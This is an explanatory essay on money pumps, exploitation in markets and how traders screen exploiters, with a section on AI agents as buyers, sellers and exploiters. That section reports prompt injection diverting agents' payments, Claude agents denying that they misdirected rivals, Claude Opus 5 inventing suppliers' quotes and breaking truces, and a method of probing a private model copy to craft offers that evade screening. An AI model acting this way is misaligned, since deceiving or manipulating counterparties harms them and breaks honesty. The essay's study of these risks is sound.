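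The agent can still detect the problem from its own records, shown in the last column of the table. An agent that refused to pay for anything it had already given up would stop with watch B, having lost $2. In a cycle of n items, it would never pay more than n − 1 fees. But it would have to refuse A while still preferring A to B, which takes the self-control of a resolute chooser. It would also turn down some sensible purchases. For example, a parent who followed this rule and had sold a pram would not buy another when expecting another child.

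The owner of the watch can't leave a whole market for good as easily as the recruit could leave the dean's office, since another C dealer may be nearby.

A list of past holdings can also miss a pump that involves chance. *Money pumping* (Armstrong, 2009) distinguishes strong money pumps from weak ones. A strong pump puts both sides back exactly where they started, so the exploiter can run it again at once. A weak pump leaves the agent where it would have been if it had never traded.

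Suppose the agent has a ticket that wins a bicycle if a coin lands heads and a radio if it lands tails. It pays to swap this for a ticket that wins a tent on heads and a lamp on tails, although it prefers the bicycle to the tent and the radio to the lamp. The coin lands heads, and the agent pays again to swap the tent for the bicycle. It has now paid twice to get the prize its first ticket would have won. But it never owned the bicycle before, so nothing appears twice in the list of things it has held. To notice the loss, it has to work out what it would own if it had refused every trade.

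The forum thread *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* comes closest to describing a shared cycle in a story about a man who would buy a new games console, find he couldn't pay his rent, and sell the console cheaply to raise money quickly. A few months later he would do much the same again. The shops made their usual profit and his friends got bargains, but as far as the person who told the story knew, nobody had planned it. Other contributors thought he was just bad at budgeting or hardly looked ahead. Either way, avoiding a particular shop or friend wouldn't have helped him, but he could have seen the pattern in his bank statements.

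### One trader with many names

An exploiter can pose as many counterparties by using several names. If the agent allows each name six swaps at $1 each, a new name is worth $6 to the exploiter, who will keep creating names as long as each costs less than that. If the agent allows only one swap per name, any cost above $1 stops the exploiter, but the agent also can't trade again with honest dealers. If new names are free, no limit per name will stop the exploiter. Bookmakers have this problem when customers they have restricted open new accounts.

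A trader can also use false names to make a market look busy. *Extrapolators Beware the Money Pump* (Haghani and White, 2025) describes the American prosecution of Gotbit, a cryptocurrency trading firm that created artificial trading volume for its clients' currencies between 2018 and 2024. This is known as wash trading, where the same people are in effect on both sides of a trade. An agent that trusts a market because many others seem to use it may be looking at the activity of one trader, whereas the agent's record of its own spending is harder to fake.

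### Posted prices

The three watch dealers could post their prices in the window and never speak to the agent. The agent would then have no offers to refuse and no one to ask why they had approached it.

Haghani and White show how an investor, whom they call Mr. X, can be pumped through posted prices. He expects an asset to keep rising at the rate it rose over the past year, and he puts twice that percentage of his wealth into it. The asset has risen 25% to $100, so he holds half of his $200 in it, which is one share. Two other traders, Ping and Pong, understand how he decides how much to hold.

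1. Ping and Pong trade a hundredth of a share with each other at $95.
2. Mr. X sees the new price. The asset's return over the past year is now 18.75%, so he wants only 37.5% of his wealth in it. He sells 0.23 shares at $95, and Ping and Pong buy them.
3. Ping and Pong trade another hundredth of a share at $100.
4. Mr. X expects 25% again and buys back 0.22 shares at $100.

The price is back where it started, but Mr. X has lost $1.15. After 1,000 rounds he has lost 99.7% of his money. Ping and Pong lose no money overall by moving the price, because whatever one loses on their tiny trades, the other gains.

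Mr. X's fault is in his beliefs, not his preferences, but he would find it just as hard to protect himself by screening counterparties. Haghani and White point out that Ping and Pong might not know they were doing anything wrong, if their trading models had found the pattern by chance. Mr. X could see from his own records that he keeps selling at $95 and buying at $100, but the asset is so volatile that he could easily blame a loss of 0.6% a round on bad luck.

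Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, study people who buy a lottery if one earlier buyer had a good experience with it. Suppose a ticket has a 90% chance of gaining $1 and a 10% chance of losing $20. It loses $1.10 on average, but about nine out of ten earlier buyers will have gained from it. They show that such people can be exploited in a market through speculative trade in an asset with no value of its own.

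Ordinary shoppers also make inconsistent choices at posted prices. Suppose coffee costs $3 and tea costs $2 one week, and a shopper buys a packet of coffee. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys tea. Each time they could have bought the other drink for less. A trader who bought the cheaper drink each week and sold it to the shopper when it was more expensive would make $2 on sales of $6.

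Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, looked for such patterns in two years of food purchases by 494 American households and found inconsistencies in 396. A hypothetical trader exploiting these inconsistencies could typically have extracted about 6% of a household's food spending, or $12.80 a month. These amounts were small enough that errors in the recorded prices could explain them. The study therefore gives little reason to think that supermarkets pump their customers, but it suggests how little an exploiter might make from a typical household.

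### How competition can protect a victim

More counterparties may also mean more competition among them. A commenter on Armstrong's post called money pumps plain arbitrage, which is a nearly riskless profit from inconsistent prices or preferences, and added, "Making use of arbitrage opportunities makes them go away."

Suppose each watch swap costs a dealer 10 cents in time and paperwork. A second C dealer could charge 90 cents and take all of the first one's business, and the first could then cut its price to 80 cents. If this happened in all three towns, the mark-ups would fall towards 10 cents. The agent would then lose 30 cents a round instead of $3. Competition would also help Mr. X, because anyone who thought his shares were worth $100 would offer him more than $95.

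In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) gives the example of someone who thinks eating an apple will save their life. They would pay $10 million for one, but the mistake costs them nothing because shops sell apples to everyone at the same price. The mistake becomes expensive if they think only one farm's apples will work and the farmer knows they believe this.

Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved in *Safety in Markets* that, in a competitive market, no consumer whose preferences change over time makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with. This holds whatever consumers believe about how they will behave later, even if those beliefs are false.

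Laibson's slides give an example with a customer called Naif, who starts with 3 units of food for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she eats on the three days, her preferences are:

on day 1: ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)

on day 2: ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃

On day 1 she cares equally about days 2 and 3. On day 2 she cares twice as much about day 2 as about day 3, a change she did not foresee. The table compares what happens when one trader at a time can make her a take-it-or-leave-it offer and when she trades at market prices.

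| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naif's food at the start | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| After a monopolist's offer on day 1 | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| After a monopolist's offer on day 2 | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |
| After trading at market prices on day 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| After trading at market prices on day 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Each of the monopolists' offers is just good enough for Naif to accept, and she ends up with less food on all three days. In the competitive market, she swaps half a unit of day 2's food for half a unit of day 3's, then swaps it back at the same rate, so she ends up with the food she started with.

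The difference arises because traders undercut each other. If one trader offered her 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 units, a rival could offer 2.95, 1.48 and 1.48 and still make a profit. The offers improve until they are worth as much as what she gives up. No trade can then reduce the market value of what she owns. Less food on every day would have a lower market value, so trading cannot leave her with that.

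*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) sets out two assumptions that the theorem relies on. The first is that consumers know current and future prices, which stay fixed. The second is that their preferences at each time are time-separable, so the value of one day's food doesn't depend on how much they eat on another day.

Without the second assumption, a customer can lose even in a competitive market. In a counterexample from Laibson and Yariv that Selden and Wei retell, a customer cares on day 1 only about what she will eat on day 3. On day 2, her utility could be ln(c₁ + ½c₂ + c₃) + c₂. Suppose food costs the same every day. If she reaches day 2 with one unit, she will eat it all that day, but if she reaches it with half a unit, she will save it all for day 3. She foresees this on day 1, so she throws half a unit away. She can't eat it on day 1 instead, because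 she would then save nothing on day 2.

The theorem also doesn't cover the owner of the watch, whose preferences form a cycle that no utility function can describe. Naif's preferences change, but a utility function describes them on each day. Free swaps at fixed market prices would still cost the watch owner nothing, since the price differences around the cycle add up to zero. But the owner would never have a reason to stop swapping, so even a cost of 10 cents per swap adds up without limit. Undercutting only slows the loss, so that the owner takes 1,000 rounds instead of 100 to lose $300.

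A customer who is protected from Dutch books can still be harmed. In another of Laibson's examples, the customer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units of food and trades at market prices until she has 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, so nobody has taken any food from her. But by her preferences on each of days 1, 2 and 3, she would rather have kept what she started with.

Economists sometimes argue that because self-impoverishing trades are uncommon, the preferences that would lead to them must be too. Laibson and Yariv's theorem weakens this inference, because customers like Naif can survive in a competitive market without losing money to a pump. Sugden (2004) models rational traders who compete for the business of non-rational consumers. He judges the outcome by the opportunities people have, since incoherent preferences give no clear standard of what is good for them, and suggests that by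 this measure the overall effects of money pumps are benign.

### Where competition fails

An agent that can't usefully screen traders could instead deal only in markets where many sellers offer everyone the same price. This would keep Naif away from the monopolists. It works less well when trading is costly, when sellers treat customers differently or when part of the price is hidden.

Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, found that when trades cost something, Dutch books are plausible only if people mispredict their own future behaviour. Naif would pay for two trades that cancel out, whereas someone with the same changing preferences who foresaw the second trade would not make the first.

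Competition also requires rivals to know that there is a profit to be made. If only the dean knows that the recruit would pay $20 for contract C, nobody else will think of offering it for $10. So hiding one's preferences can backfire once a single exploiter has discovered them, because the rivals who would undercut that exploiter don't know about them. An agent in this position might lose less by announcing its preferences to everyone. But if the exploiter could supply only part of the cycle, the announcement might attract someone who could supply the rest.

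Mark-ups can fall slowly as more informed sellers compete. Laibson considers customers who misjudge each product's value by a random amount and buy whichever seems the best deal. If their errors follow a bell curve, a mark-up of $1 with ten sellers falls to 61 cents with a hundred and 32 cents with a million. If the errors are spread evenly over a fixed range, the same $1 mark-up falls to 10 cents with a hundred sellers.

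Hidden charges can keep profits high even without such errors. In *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017) model firms that set a visible price and an additional charge that naive customers ignore unless some firm reveals it. Suppose a product costs $100 to supply and the hidden charge is $60. If firms can cut the visible price freely, they compete it down to $40. Customers then pay $100 in total, and the firms make nothing from the deception.

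But firms can't always cut the visible price that far. A credit card company that paid people to take its card, for example, would attract customers who never used it. If the visible price can't go below $70, customers pay $130 and the firms make $30 on each. A firm can win more business only by revealing the hidden charges, after which nobody will pay more than the product is worth to them. The table shows when revealing the charges is worthwhile for one of several equal firms, with profits averaged over all customers.

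| Value to a customer | Number of firms | Profit from keeping quiet | Most it could make by revealing | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 5 | $6 | $20 | Reveals the charge |
| $104 | 5 | $6 | $4 | Keeps quiet |
| $104 | 10 | $3 | $4 | Reveals the charge |
| $90 | Any number | $30 ÷ number of firms | Nothing | Keeps quiet |

More competition helps in the third row, because each firm has less to lose by telling the truth, but it can't help in the last row, where the product is worth less than it costs to supply. No firm could sell that product to customers who understood the price, so no firm has a reason to explain the price.

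A better product elsewhere in the market can have the same effect, because customers who learn about the hidden charge may switch to that product instead of buying from the firm that told them. Heidhues and colleagues use this to explain why expensive, actively managed investment funds survive alongside cheap index funds. In their account, naive investors notice the fee for joining a fund but ignore the yearly management fee, while informed investors buy the index funds and so put little pressure on the expensive funds to change.

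Honest firms may not win the customers they educate. Laibson describes a bank whose naive customers pay fees that informed customers know how to avoid. Suppose an account costs $100 to run, half the customers pay $90 in fees, and the others spend $10 worth of effort avoiding them. Competition brings the opening price down to $55, so naive customers pay $145 in total, while informed customers bear a cost of $65, including their effort. If a rival that charged $100 with no hidden fees explained this to the naive customers, they would do better to stay with their bank and avoid the fees.

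The watch dealers have a similar reason to keep quiet. The agent sees every $1 mark-up but doesn't add up the cost of a whole round. A rival dealer who noticed the cycle could win the agent's business by charging 90 cents. If the rival explained the cycle, the agent might stop swapping watches, and the rival would lose that business too.

Making it easier to compare sellers doesn't necessarily help either. *Competition in search markets with naive consumers* (Gamp and Krähmer, 2022) studies firms that can design inferior products to sell to people who misjudge them. As searching becomes easier in the model, the share of superior products falls towards zero. Inferior products also harm the customers who can recognise them, because those customers have to search longer to find something good.

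## AI agents as exploiters and as targets

AI agents built on language models can now shop, sell and haggle for their owners. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, many agents accepted bad deals, and some kept accepting them even when they could see a record of their losses. They did so although an agent can read a hundred offers in seconds and keep a complete record of its trades, which should make it harder to exploit than a person.

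### Buyers that watch the price

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) studied markets where the seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer doesn't, as with a mechanic or a dentist. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played all four sellers and all four buyers. Each buyer had an equal chance of a minor or a serious problem. A minor treatment cost the seller $2 and fixed only minor problems, while a major treatment cost $6 and fixed both kinds. A fix was worth $10 to the buyer, who could instead stay out of the market and receive $1.60.

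Without any rules, a seller does best by giving everyone the minor treatment and charging the price of the major one. The minor treatment works half the time, so the buyer gains $5 minus the price on average. In markets that ran only once, sellers told to maximise their own payoff charged about $7 for the major treatment, and no buyer entered. Buyers were right to stay out, because they would have lost $2 on average.

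The buyers judged less well under a rule that made sellers charge for the treatment they gave. Under this rule, a seller has a reason to choose the more profitable treatment, which a buyer can work out from the prices and costs. The table gives rounded average prices. The buyer's expected gain assumes that sellers choose the more profitable treatment and are honest if both are equally profitable.

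| Instructions to sellers | Minor price | Major price | Seller's profit (minor, major) | Buyer's expected gain | Buyers who came |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | $5 | $9 | $3, $3 | $3 | None |
| No stated goal | $4 | $7 | $2, $1 | $1 | All |
| Care only about fairness | $6 | $8 | $4, $2 | −$1 | None |
| Maximise the joint payoff | $2 | $3 | $0, −$3 | $3 | All |

In the first row, the buyers refused prices that gave the seller no reason to cheat. They were lucky to refuse, because cheating was common among these sellers even though they gained nothing from it. In the second row, every buyer accepted an offer worth less than the $1.60 for staying out. The buyers seem to have looked at how high the prices were and ignored whether those prices gave the seller a reason to cheat.

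Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets without the rule about charging. When the sellers had instructions to maximise their own payoff, hardly any buyers came at first. The sellers then cut their prices, and from the fourth round almost every buyer came. The sellers kept choosing the minor treatment for nearly every serious problem.

In half of these markets, buyers could recognise a seller they had dealt with before. This should have helped them screen, but the four buyers earned only $55 between them over the 16 rounds, compared with $102 if they had stayed out and $160 for buyers who couldn't tell the sellers apart. When the sellers had no stated goal, buyers earned more if they could recognise sellers ($184) than if they couldn't ($103).

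Each buyer's instructions included a record of the prices it had seen, its choices and its payoffs, so the buyers had the evidence they needed. They were able to refuse, and did so when prices were high, but they didn't refuse when a low price came with bad treatment.

People don't necessarily do better than AI agents. Erlei and Meub compare their results with a 2011 experiment on human subjects in nearly the same market. Human buyers who could recognise sellers earned $0.94 a round on average and the GPT-5.1 buyers earned $0.87 from the self-interested sellers, but both groups would have earned more by staying out of the market.

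The sellers' main advantage was knowledge of the goods, because they knew which treatment each buyer needed. But an exploiter could also learn about the buyers themselves, such as their habit of judging by price, and other experiments have found habits that are even easier to exploit.

### Fast replies and friendly requests

A seller can win a sale from some AI shopping agents just by answering first. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents ordered meals or hired contractors for customers, and other agents answered for the businesses. The customers' agents had instructions to find the cheapest business that met every requirement, but all the models favoured the first proposal they received. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third.

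An exploiter who knows this can charge more than its rivals and reply sooner. It doesn't need to know anything about the particular customer.

Bansal and colleagues also had businesses try to manipulate the agents with invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about rivals, and hidden text disguised as instructions to the agent (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small models that anyone can download did badly, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the manipulator. But Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the models that took the first proposal every time in some of the tests, so a seller could still take advantage of it without being dishonest.

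Competition didn't reliably protect these agents either. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 4% with GPT-4o. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. All of them are at least a year old, and newer models may compare offers more carefully.

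Customers can also exploit a selling agent by asking for favours. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office. Employees talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free goods, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. One employee asked why it gave staff 25% off when "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". The agent agreed this was a problem and announced it would end the discounts, but offered them again within days.

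Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a second agent as manager. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items halved. The manager turned down more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up the whole price of an item, while a discount gave up only part.

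Most weeks were profitable by the end of this phase, although employees still found ways to trick the agents. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price, which would have let them resell the bars at a profit. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal journalists test the shop in their newsroom. Within days the agent had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, according to a reporter's account in the AI Incident Database. The shop lost more than $1,000, according to the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025).

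Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful. If so, the customers were using their knowledge of the agent, which they had found tended to say yes. Screening them out would have been difficult, because the people asking for discounts were the shop's ordinary customers.

### Stronger models against weaker ones

An agent can also lose because the other side haggles better. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports on a week in December 2025 when Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. The employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and then had no further say. In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

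Anthropic ran four versions of the market, three of them for research. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

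The owners didn't notice. On a scale where 4 was fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

None of these losses required cyclic preferences. Haiku's owners got worse prices but still found the deals acceptable, so an agent that checked only whether each deal was acceptable would have had no reason to refuse. An owner could have spotted the price difference by running the same sale with another model, as Anthropic did.

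One agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. An agent can avoid paying for something twice by checking a record of past holdings, but only if somebody has told it what its owner holds.

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested more directly how agents use what they know about the other trader. They had ten models swap goods, bargain over a price and bid in auctions, with copies of the same model on both sides in the main tests. Before some swaps, each agent learned only which goods the other valued more, while before others it learned exactly how much the other valued them.

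Knowing each other's exact values helped some pairs of agents find better swaps. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 72% of the greatest possible joint gain when they knew only the order of each other's preferences, and 86% when they knew the exact values. But GPT-6 Sol fell from 98% to 91%. Its agents made more counteroffers that increased their own gain at the other's expense and reduced the total. In one example from the study, two agents who knew only the order swapped two units for two. With exact values, one agent gave one unit and got two, and the joint gain was a quarter smaller.

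In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each named one price. When the traders knew everyone's exact values, the sellers asked for more than the buyers offered, so trades that would have helped both sides failed. The joint gain fell from 95% to 64% of the maximum for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 97% to 62% for Grok 4.7.

Erdogan and colleagues' results show that some current models use knowledge of the other side to demand more when told only to maximise their own gains. Both sides had the same information in these tests, so the figures don't show how much an exploiter would gain if only it had that information.

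### Agents that exploit their rivals

Andon Labs, the company that helped run Anthropic's shop, also tests models in a simulated vending-machine business. In the version described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs the business for a simulated year, and some suppliers try to take advantage of it. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location.

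Claude was far less generous there than when it ran the shop in Anthropic's office. Futurism reported that it directed rivals to expensive suppliers, denied this months later in simulated time, and sold chocolate bars at a large mark-up to rivals desperate for stock. A later model, Claude Opus 5, invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, a Chinese model.

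An invented quote gives the supplier a false belief, and the supplier can defend itself by asking to see the quote. The sale to a desperate rival is closer to what the dean did, because the seller used what it knew about the buyer. But even a rival with coherent preferences would pay a high price to avoid an empty machine, so this wasn't a money pump.

The tests differ too much to show that Claude turned from a victim into an exploiter as it improved. The office shop had real customers who made friendly requests, while the simulation had competitors and a profit target, so the same model might be generous in the shop and ruthless in the simulation. An agent that screens its counterparties therefore can't rely on how a model has behaved in another role.

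### Whether a model's preferences can be pumped

The agents in these experiments lost money because they took the first offer, gave in to requests or haggled badly. An agent with coherent preferences could make all of these mistakes. A money pump like the dean's would work only on a model with cyclic preferences.

There is mixed evidence on whether AI agents have preference cycles that a money pump could exploit. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite five studies from 2023 to 2025 in which language models behaved much as expected utility theory predicts, including in choices about risk and time. A model that fitted the theory perfectly would have no such cycle. But Hadfield and Koh also cite Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), who challenge the idea that models have stable preferences, and add that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

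The three questions that would expose the recruit's cycle (A or B, B or C, C or A) are a less reliable test of a language model, which may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C, but gives the wrong answer to any question 10% of the time. Its three answers form a circle if it gets only "C or A" wrong, or if it gets only that question right:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

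So 9% of such tests would show a cycle in a model that doesn't have one. A tester has to repeat the questions to tell occasional mistakes from a lasting cycle.

An exploiter can also make money from occasional mistakes. Suppose the model holds A, and the exploiter keeps offering to swap it for B for a $1 fee. The model accepts by mistake after ten offers on average, then usually pays another $1 to get A back, losing $2 in about eleven offers. That would hardly be worth a human exploiter's time, but an automated one might make eleven offers for a few cents.

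A model whose choices depended on wording would be even easier to exploit. If it preferred A to B under one description of a swap and B to A under another, the exploiter would need only two goods and could alternate between the descriptions.

The effect of wording varies between experiments. Erlei and Meub's sellers under-treated nearly all serious problems, but only 2% to 6% of them when a sentence in their instructions told them to care about fairness or the joint payoff. But Erlei and Meub also describe GPT-5.1 as relatively robust to slight changes in language. In Anthropic's market for used belongings, telling an agent to haggle aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its chance of selling, and none on prices after Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices.

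An exploiter usually can't change the owner's instructions, but it can choose how to present an offer, and presentation affects what some small models choose. When Bansal and colleagues listed three identical businesses, the small model Qwen3-4B chose the third one 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. But those three models favoured whichever proposal arrived first, so a model can pass one consistency test and fail a very similar one.

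### Questioning a copy in private

The dean had to find out each recruit's preferences separately, but an exploiter of AI agents may be able to learn about thousands of them at once, because many agents run on the same model and anyone can usually pay to use it. The exploiter could question the model in private, then use what it learned on every agent that runs on it.

Suppose the exploiter wants to know how a model compares 100 goods, which form 4,950 possible pairs. Asking about each pair ten times takes 49,500 questions, which would cost about $50 at a tenth of a cent each. If 10,000 agents use the model, that is about half a cent per agent. By comparison, the dean spent $100 to learn about one recruit. This exploiter would profit by taking ten cents from each agent once.

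An agent might become suspicious of a trader who makes small offers and watches what it accepts, but it can't see the offers that the trader makes privately to another copy of itself. The trader can test 50 versions of an offer on that copy, learn which ones make it suspicious, and send real customers' agents only the version that the copy accepted most readily. That offer would then trigger few of the warnings that the agents' screening relies on.

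This argument is about what exploiters could do, and the trading experiments support it only indirectly, by suggesting that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. The manager in the second phase of Anthropic's shop had many of the same blind spots as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic attributed this to both running on the same model. After the first phase, Anthropic had already warned that agents based on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons.

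The GPT-5.1 buyers also tended to choose the same seller. Sellers with any customers served about three of the four buyers on average, compared with 1.5 in the experiment with people. Someone who knew how one GPT-5.1 buyer chose could therefore have predicted what most of the others would choose. This doesn't prove that the buyers shared a hidden fault, because any buyers who simply looked for the lowest price would cluster too.

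Rehearsing a trade many times is also practical. For Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent Claude agents to trade books for them, and Anthropic then re-ran every trading session dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than its instructions did, so knowing only the model would already help an exploiter. Hadfield and Koh discuss a related idea from computer science, in which AI agents choose their moves by predicting what other agents will do.

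But a private copy doesn't have the information the owner has given the real agent. Erdogan and colleagues give the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. That limit is in the real agent's instructions, so questioning a copy won't reveal it. Questioning a copy won't reveal the owner's tastes either. In the book market, each agent had a five-minute chat with its owner, and its ranking of ten books then agreed with the owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A copy that has never spoken to the owner has even less information about those tastes. Questioning a copy is therefore most useful for learning a model's general habits, such as taking the first offer or giving in to repeated requests.

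Owners can also change their agents. In the second phase of the office shop, Anthropic made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and better prompts reduced its unwise discounts. An owner could make a shopping agent wait for three proposals before paying, which would remove the reward for answering first. If every owner chose different rules, an exploiter would learn less from any one copy of an agent.

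Many owners will probably keep the standard settings, though, and both of Anthropic's trading experiments suggest that some kinds of instruction have little effect. Changing the model may help more. The exploiter would then have to question the new model, but in the example that costs only another $50.

A spending limit caps an owner's losses even if the exploiter knows everything about the agent. If the owner allows at most $5 of fees to any one trader, that trader can take no more than $5. An exploiter could still collect $50,000 from 10,000 such agents, so the scheme may still be profitable. The limit also works only if the agent can tell when two names belong to the same trader.

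Owners and developers can question a copy too. Anthropic's staff spent months trying to trick the office shopkeeper, and the company learned from their successes what to fix. A company that sells a shopping agent could do the same before releasing it, and could send every customer the correction. An exploiter who had learned about the fault could then no longer use it against any of those customers.

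## Whether screening survives in markets full of AI arbitrage agents

An arbitrage agent is a program that searches for inconsistent prices or choices and trades on them. Simple versions have traded shares, cryptocurrencies and election bets for years, and records from those markets show whether the traders they exploited refused to trade, moved elsewhere or lost money. A company that sells shopping agents can correct a fault in all of them at once, but arbitrage agents can immediately start searching for another.

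### What AI traders change in the decision rule

The decision rule for suspicious offers weighs the usual gain from an ordinary trade against the usual loss from trading with an exploiter. AI traders could change every quantity in this rule. They could raise the share of offers that come from exploiters, learn to look like ordinary traders, and take much less per trade but return far more often. They could also make checking easier for both sides.

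When each exploiter takes very little, refusing suspicious offers can lose the agent more than it saves. Suppose an ordinary trade earns the agent $1, each exploiter takes 1 cent, and 1,000 of the 10,000 offers it receives come from exploiters. The same warning sign as before catches 90% of exploiters and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary traders. If the agent refuses flagged offers, it stops 900 exploiters and saves $9, but it turns away 450 ordinary traders and loses $450. Even if the check is free, the agent does better to accept the small losses unless the check flags fewer than one ordinary trader in a thousand.

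Accepting small losses to exploiters stops making sense if the losses come often enough. The agent makes a net gain as long as it meets fewer than 100 exploiters for each ordinary trader. If it meets 1,000, it loses $10 to exploiters for every $1 it earns from ordinary traders.

Cheap checking helps when each loss is larger. When each loss was $3 and exploiters made 10% of offers, refusing flagged offers was worth about 22 cents per offer. That wouldn't justify ten minutes of a person's time, but a program that checked each offer for a cent would be worth running. However, the exploiter can run a similar program to test each offer for a cent before sending it.

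### Two predictions

The Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) predicted that AI systems would find and exploit weaknesses in economic systems "at an unprecedented speed, scale, and scope". If so, screening may become impractical. An exploiter that an agent has refused can easily return under a new name and vary its offers until the agent accepts one. In fast markets, the agent has no time to identify its counterparty. Some markets are also too valuable to leave. Someone saving for retirement, for example, can hardly give up shares because other traders are faster.

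But defenders can use AI too, and a platform can screen for all its customers at once. Suppose it costs $1,000 to investigate a trader who takes $5 from each of 10,000 people. None of them would pay for the investigation, but a platform that did would save them $50,000 in total. Competition among exploiters may also leave little profit for any of them.

Programs won't necessarily compete with each other. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence that something similar happened after German petrol stations adopted algorithmic pricing in 2017. Exploiters' programs might also learn not to undercut each other.

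### Speed races in share trading

When news changes what a share is worth, a dealer's posted price on a stock exchange is out of date until the dealer cancels it, and fast traders race to trade at the old price. They don't need secret information, because the exchange handles requests one at a time, and someone's request comes first even if everyone sees the news at the same moment.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races using nine weeks of messages sent to the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015. Ordinary market data show only the winner of a race, but the messages also include the failed attempts. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day. The most common winning margin over the next trader was five to ten millionths of a second.

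The average race was worth about £2, which added up to roughly £1,100 a day for each company's stock. Races made up 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them. Those six did about 80% of the buying and selling at out-of-date prices, and slower firms had posted more than half of the prices they traded at.

Anyone can trade at a price posted on an exchange, and nobody can investigate a counterparty in ten millionths of a second. Dealers therefore recover their losses by charging everyone slightly more. Aquilina and colleagues estimate this charge at about 0.005% of the value traded, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. They also estimate that ending the races between fast traders would cut the cost of trading by 17%, and that these races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. An investor who gave up shares to avoid the charge would almost certainly lose more money than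 they saved.

These figures are more than ten years old. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found that orders for American futures (contracts to trade at a set price later) still arrive within millionths of a second of each other, and gives races as the most likely reason. But the public data it used leave out failed attempts, so it couldn't confirm that races were the cause or measure a toll.

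### Bots that trade around cryptocurrency orders

On Ethereum, a shared public record of cryptocurrency transactions, an order normally waits in a public queue before it goes through. Anyone can see what the customer wants to buy and the worst price they will accept. Suppose a coin costs $100 and a customer will pay up to $102. In a sandwich attack, a bot buys first and pushes the price up, so the customer pays almost $102. The customer's purchase raises the price further, and the bot then sells at a profit.

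Like the dean's scheme, a sandwich attack uses knowledge of the customer, but it doesn't require any fault in the customer's preferences. The customer only has to announce an order before it goes through.

*Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) followed 36,205 victims of sandwich attacks from late 2024 and early 2025. Within 60 days of a first attack, about 37% switched to a private channel, which sends orders to the people who assemble the record without showing them to everyone. By the seventh attack, the share had reached 54%. Only about 7.5% of victims made no further transactions in the 60 days after their first attack.

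Some who switched would probably have done so anyway, because the private share of all Ethereum transactions rose from 32% to 50% over the same four months. People who had lost more money were hardly more likely to switch. Many victims traded again on the same day, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the attack and so had no reason to screen.

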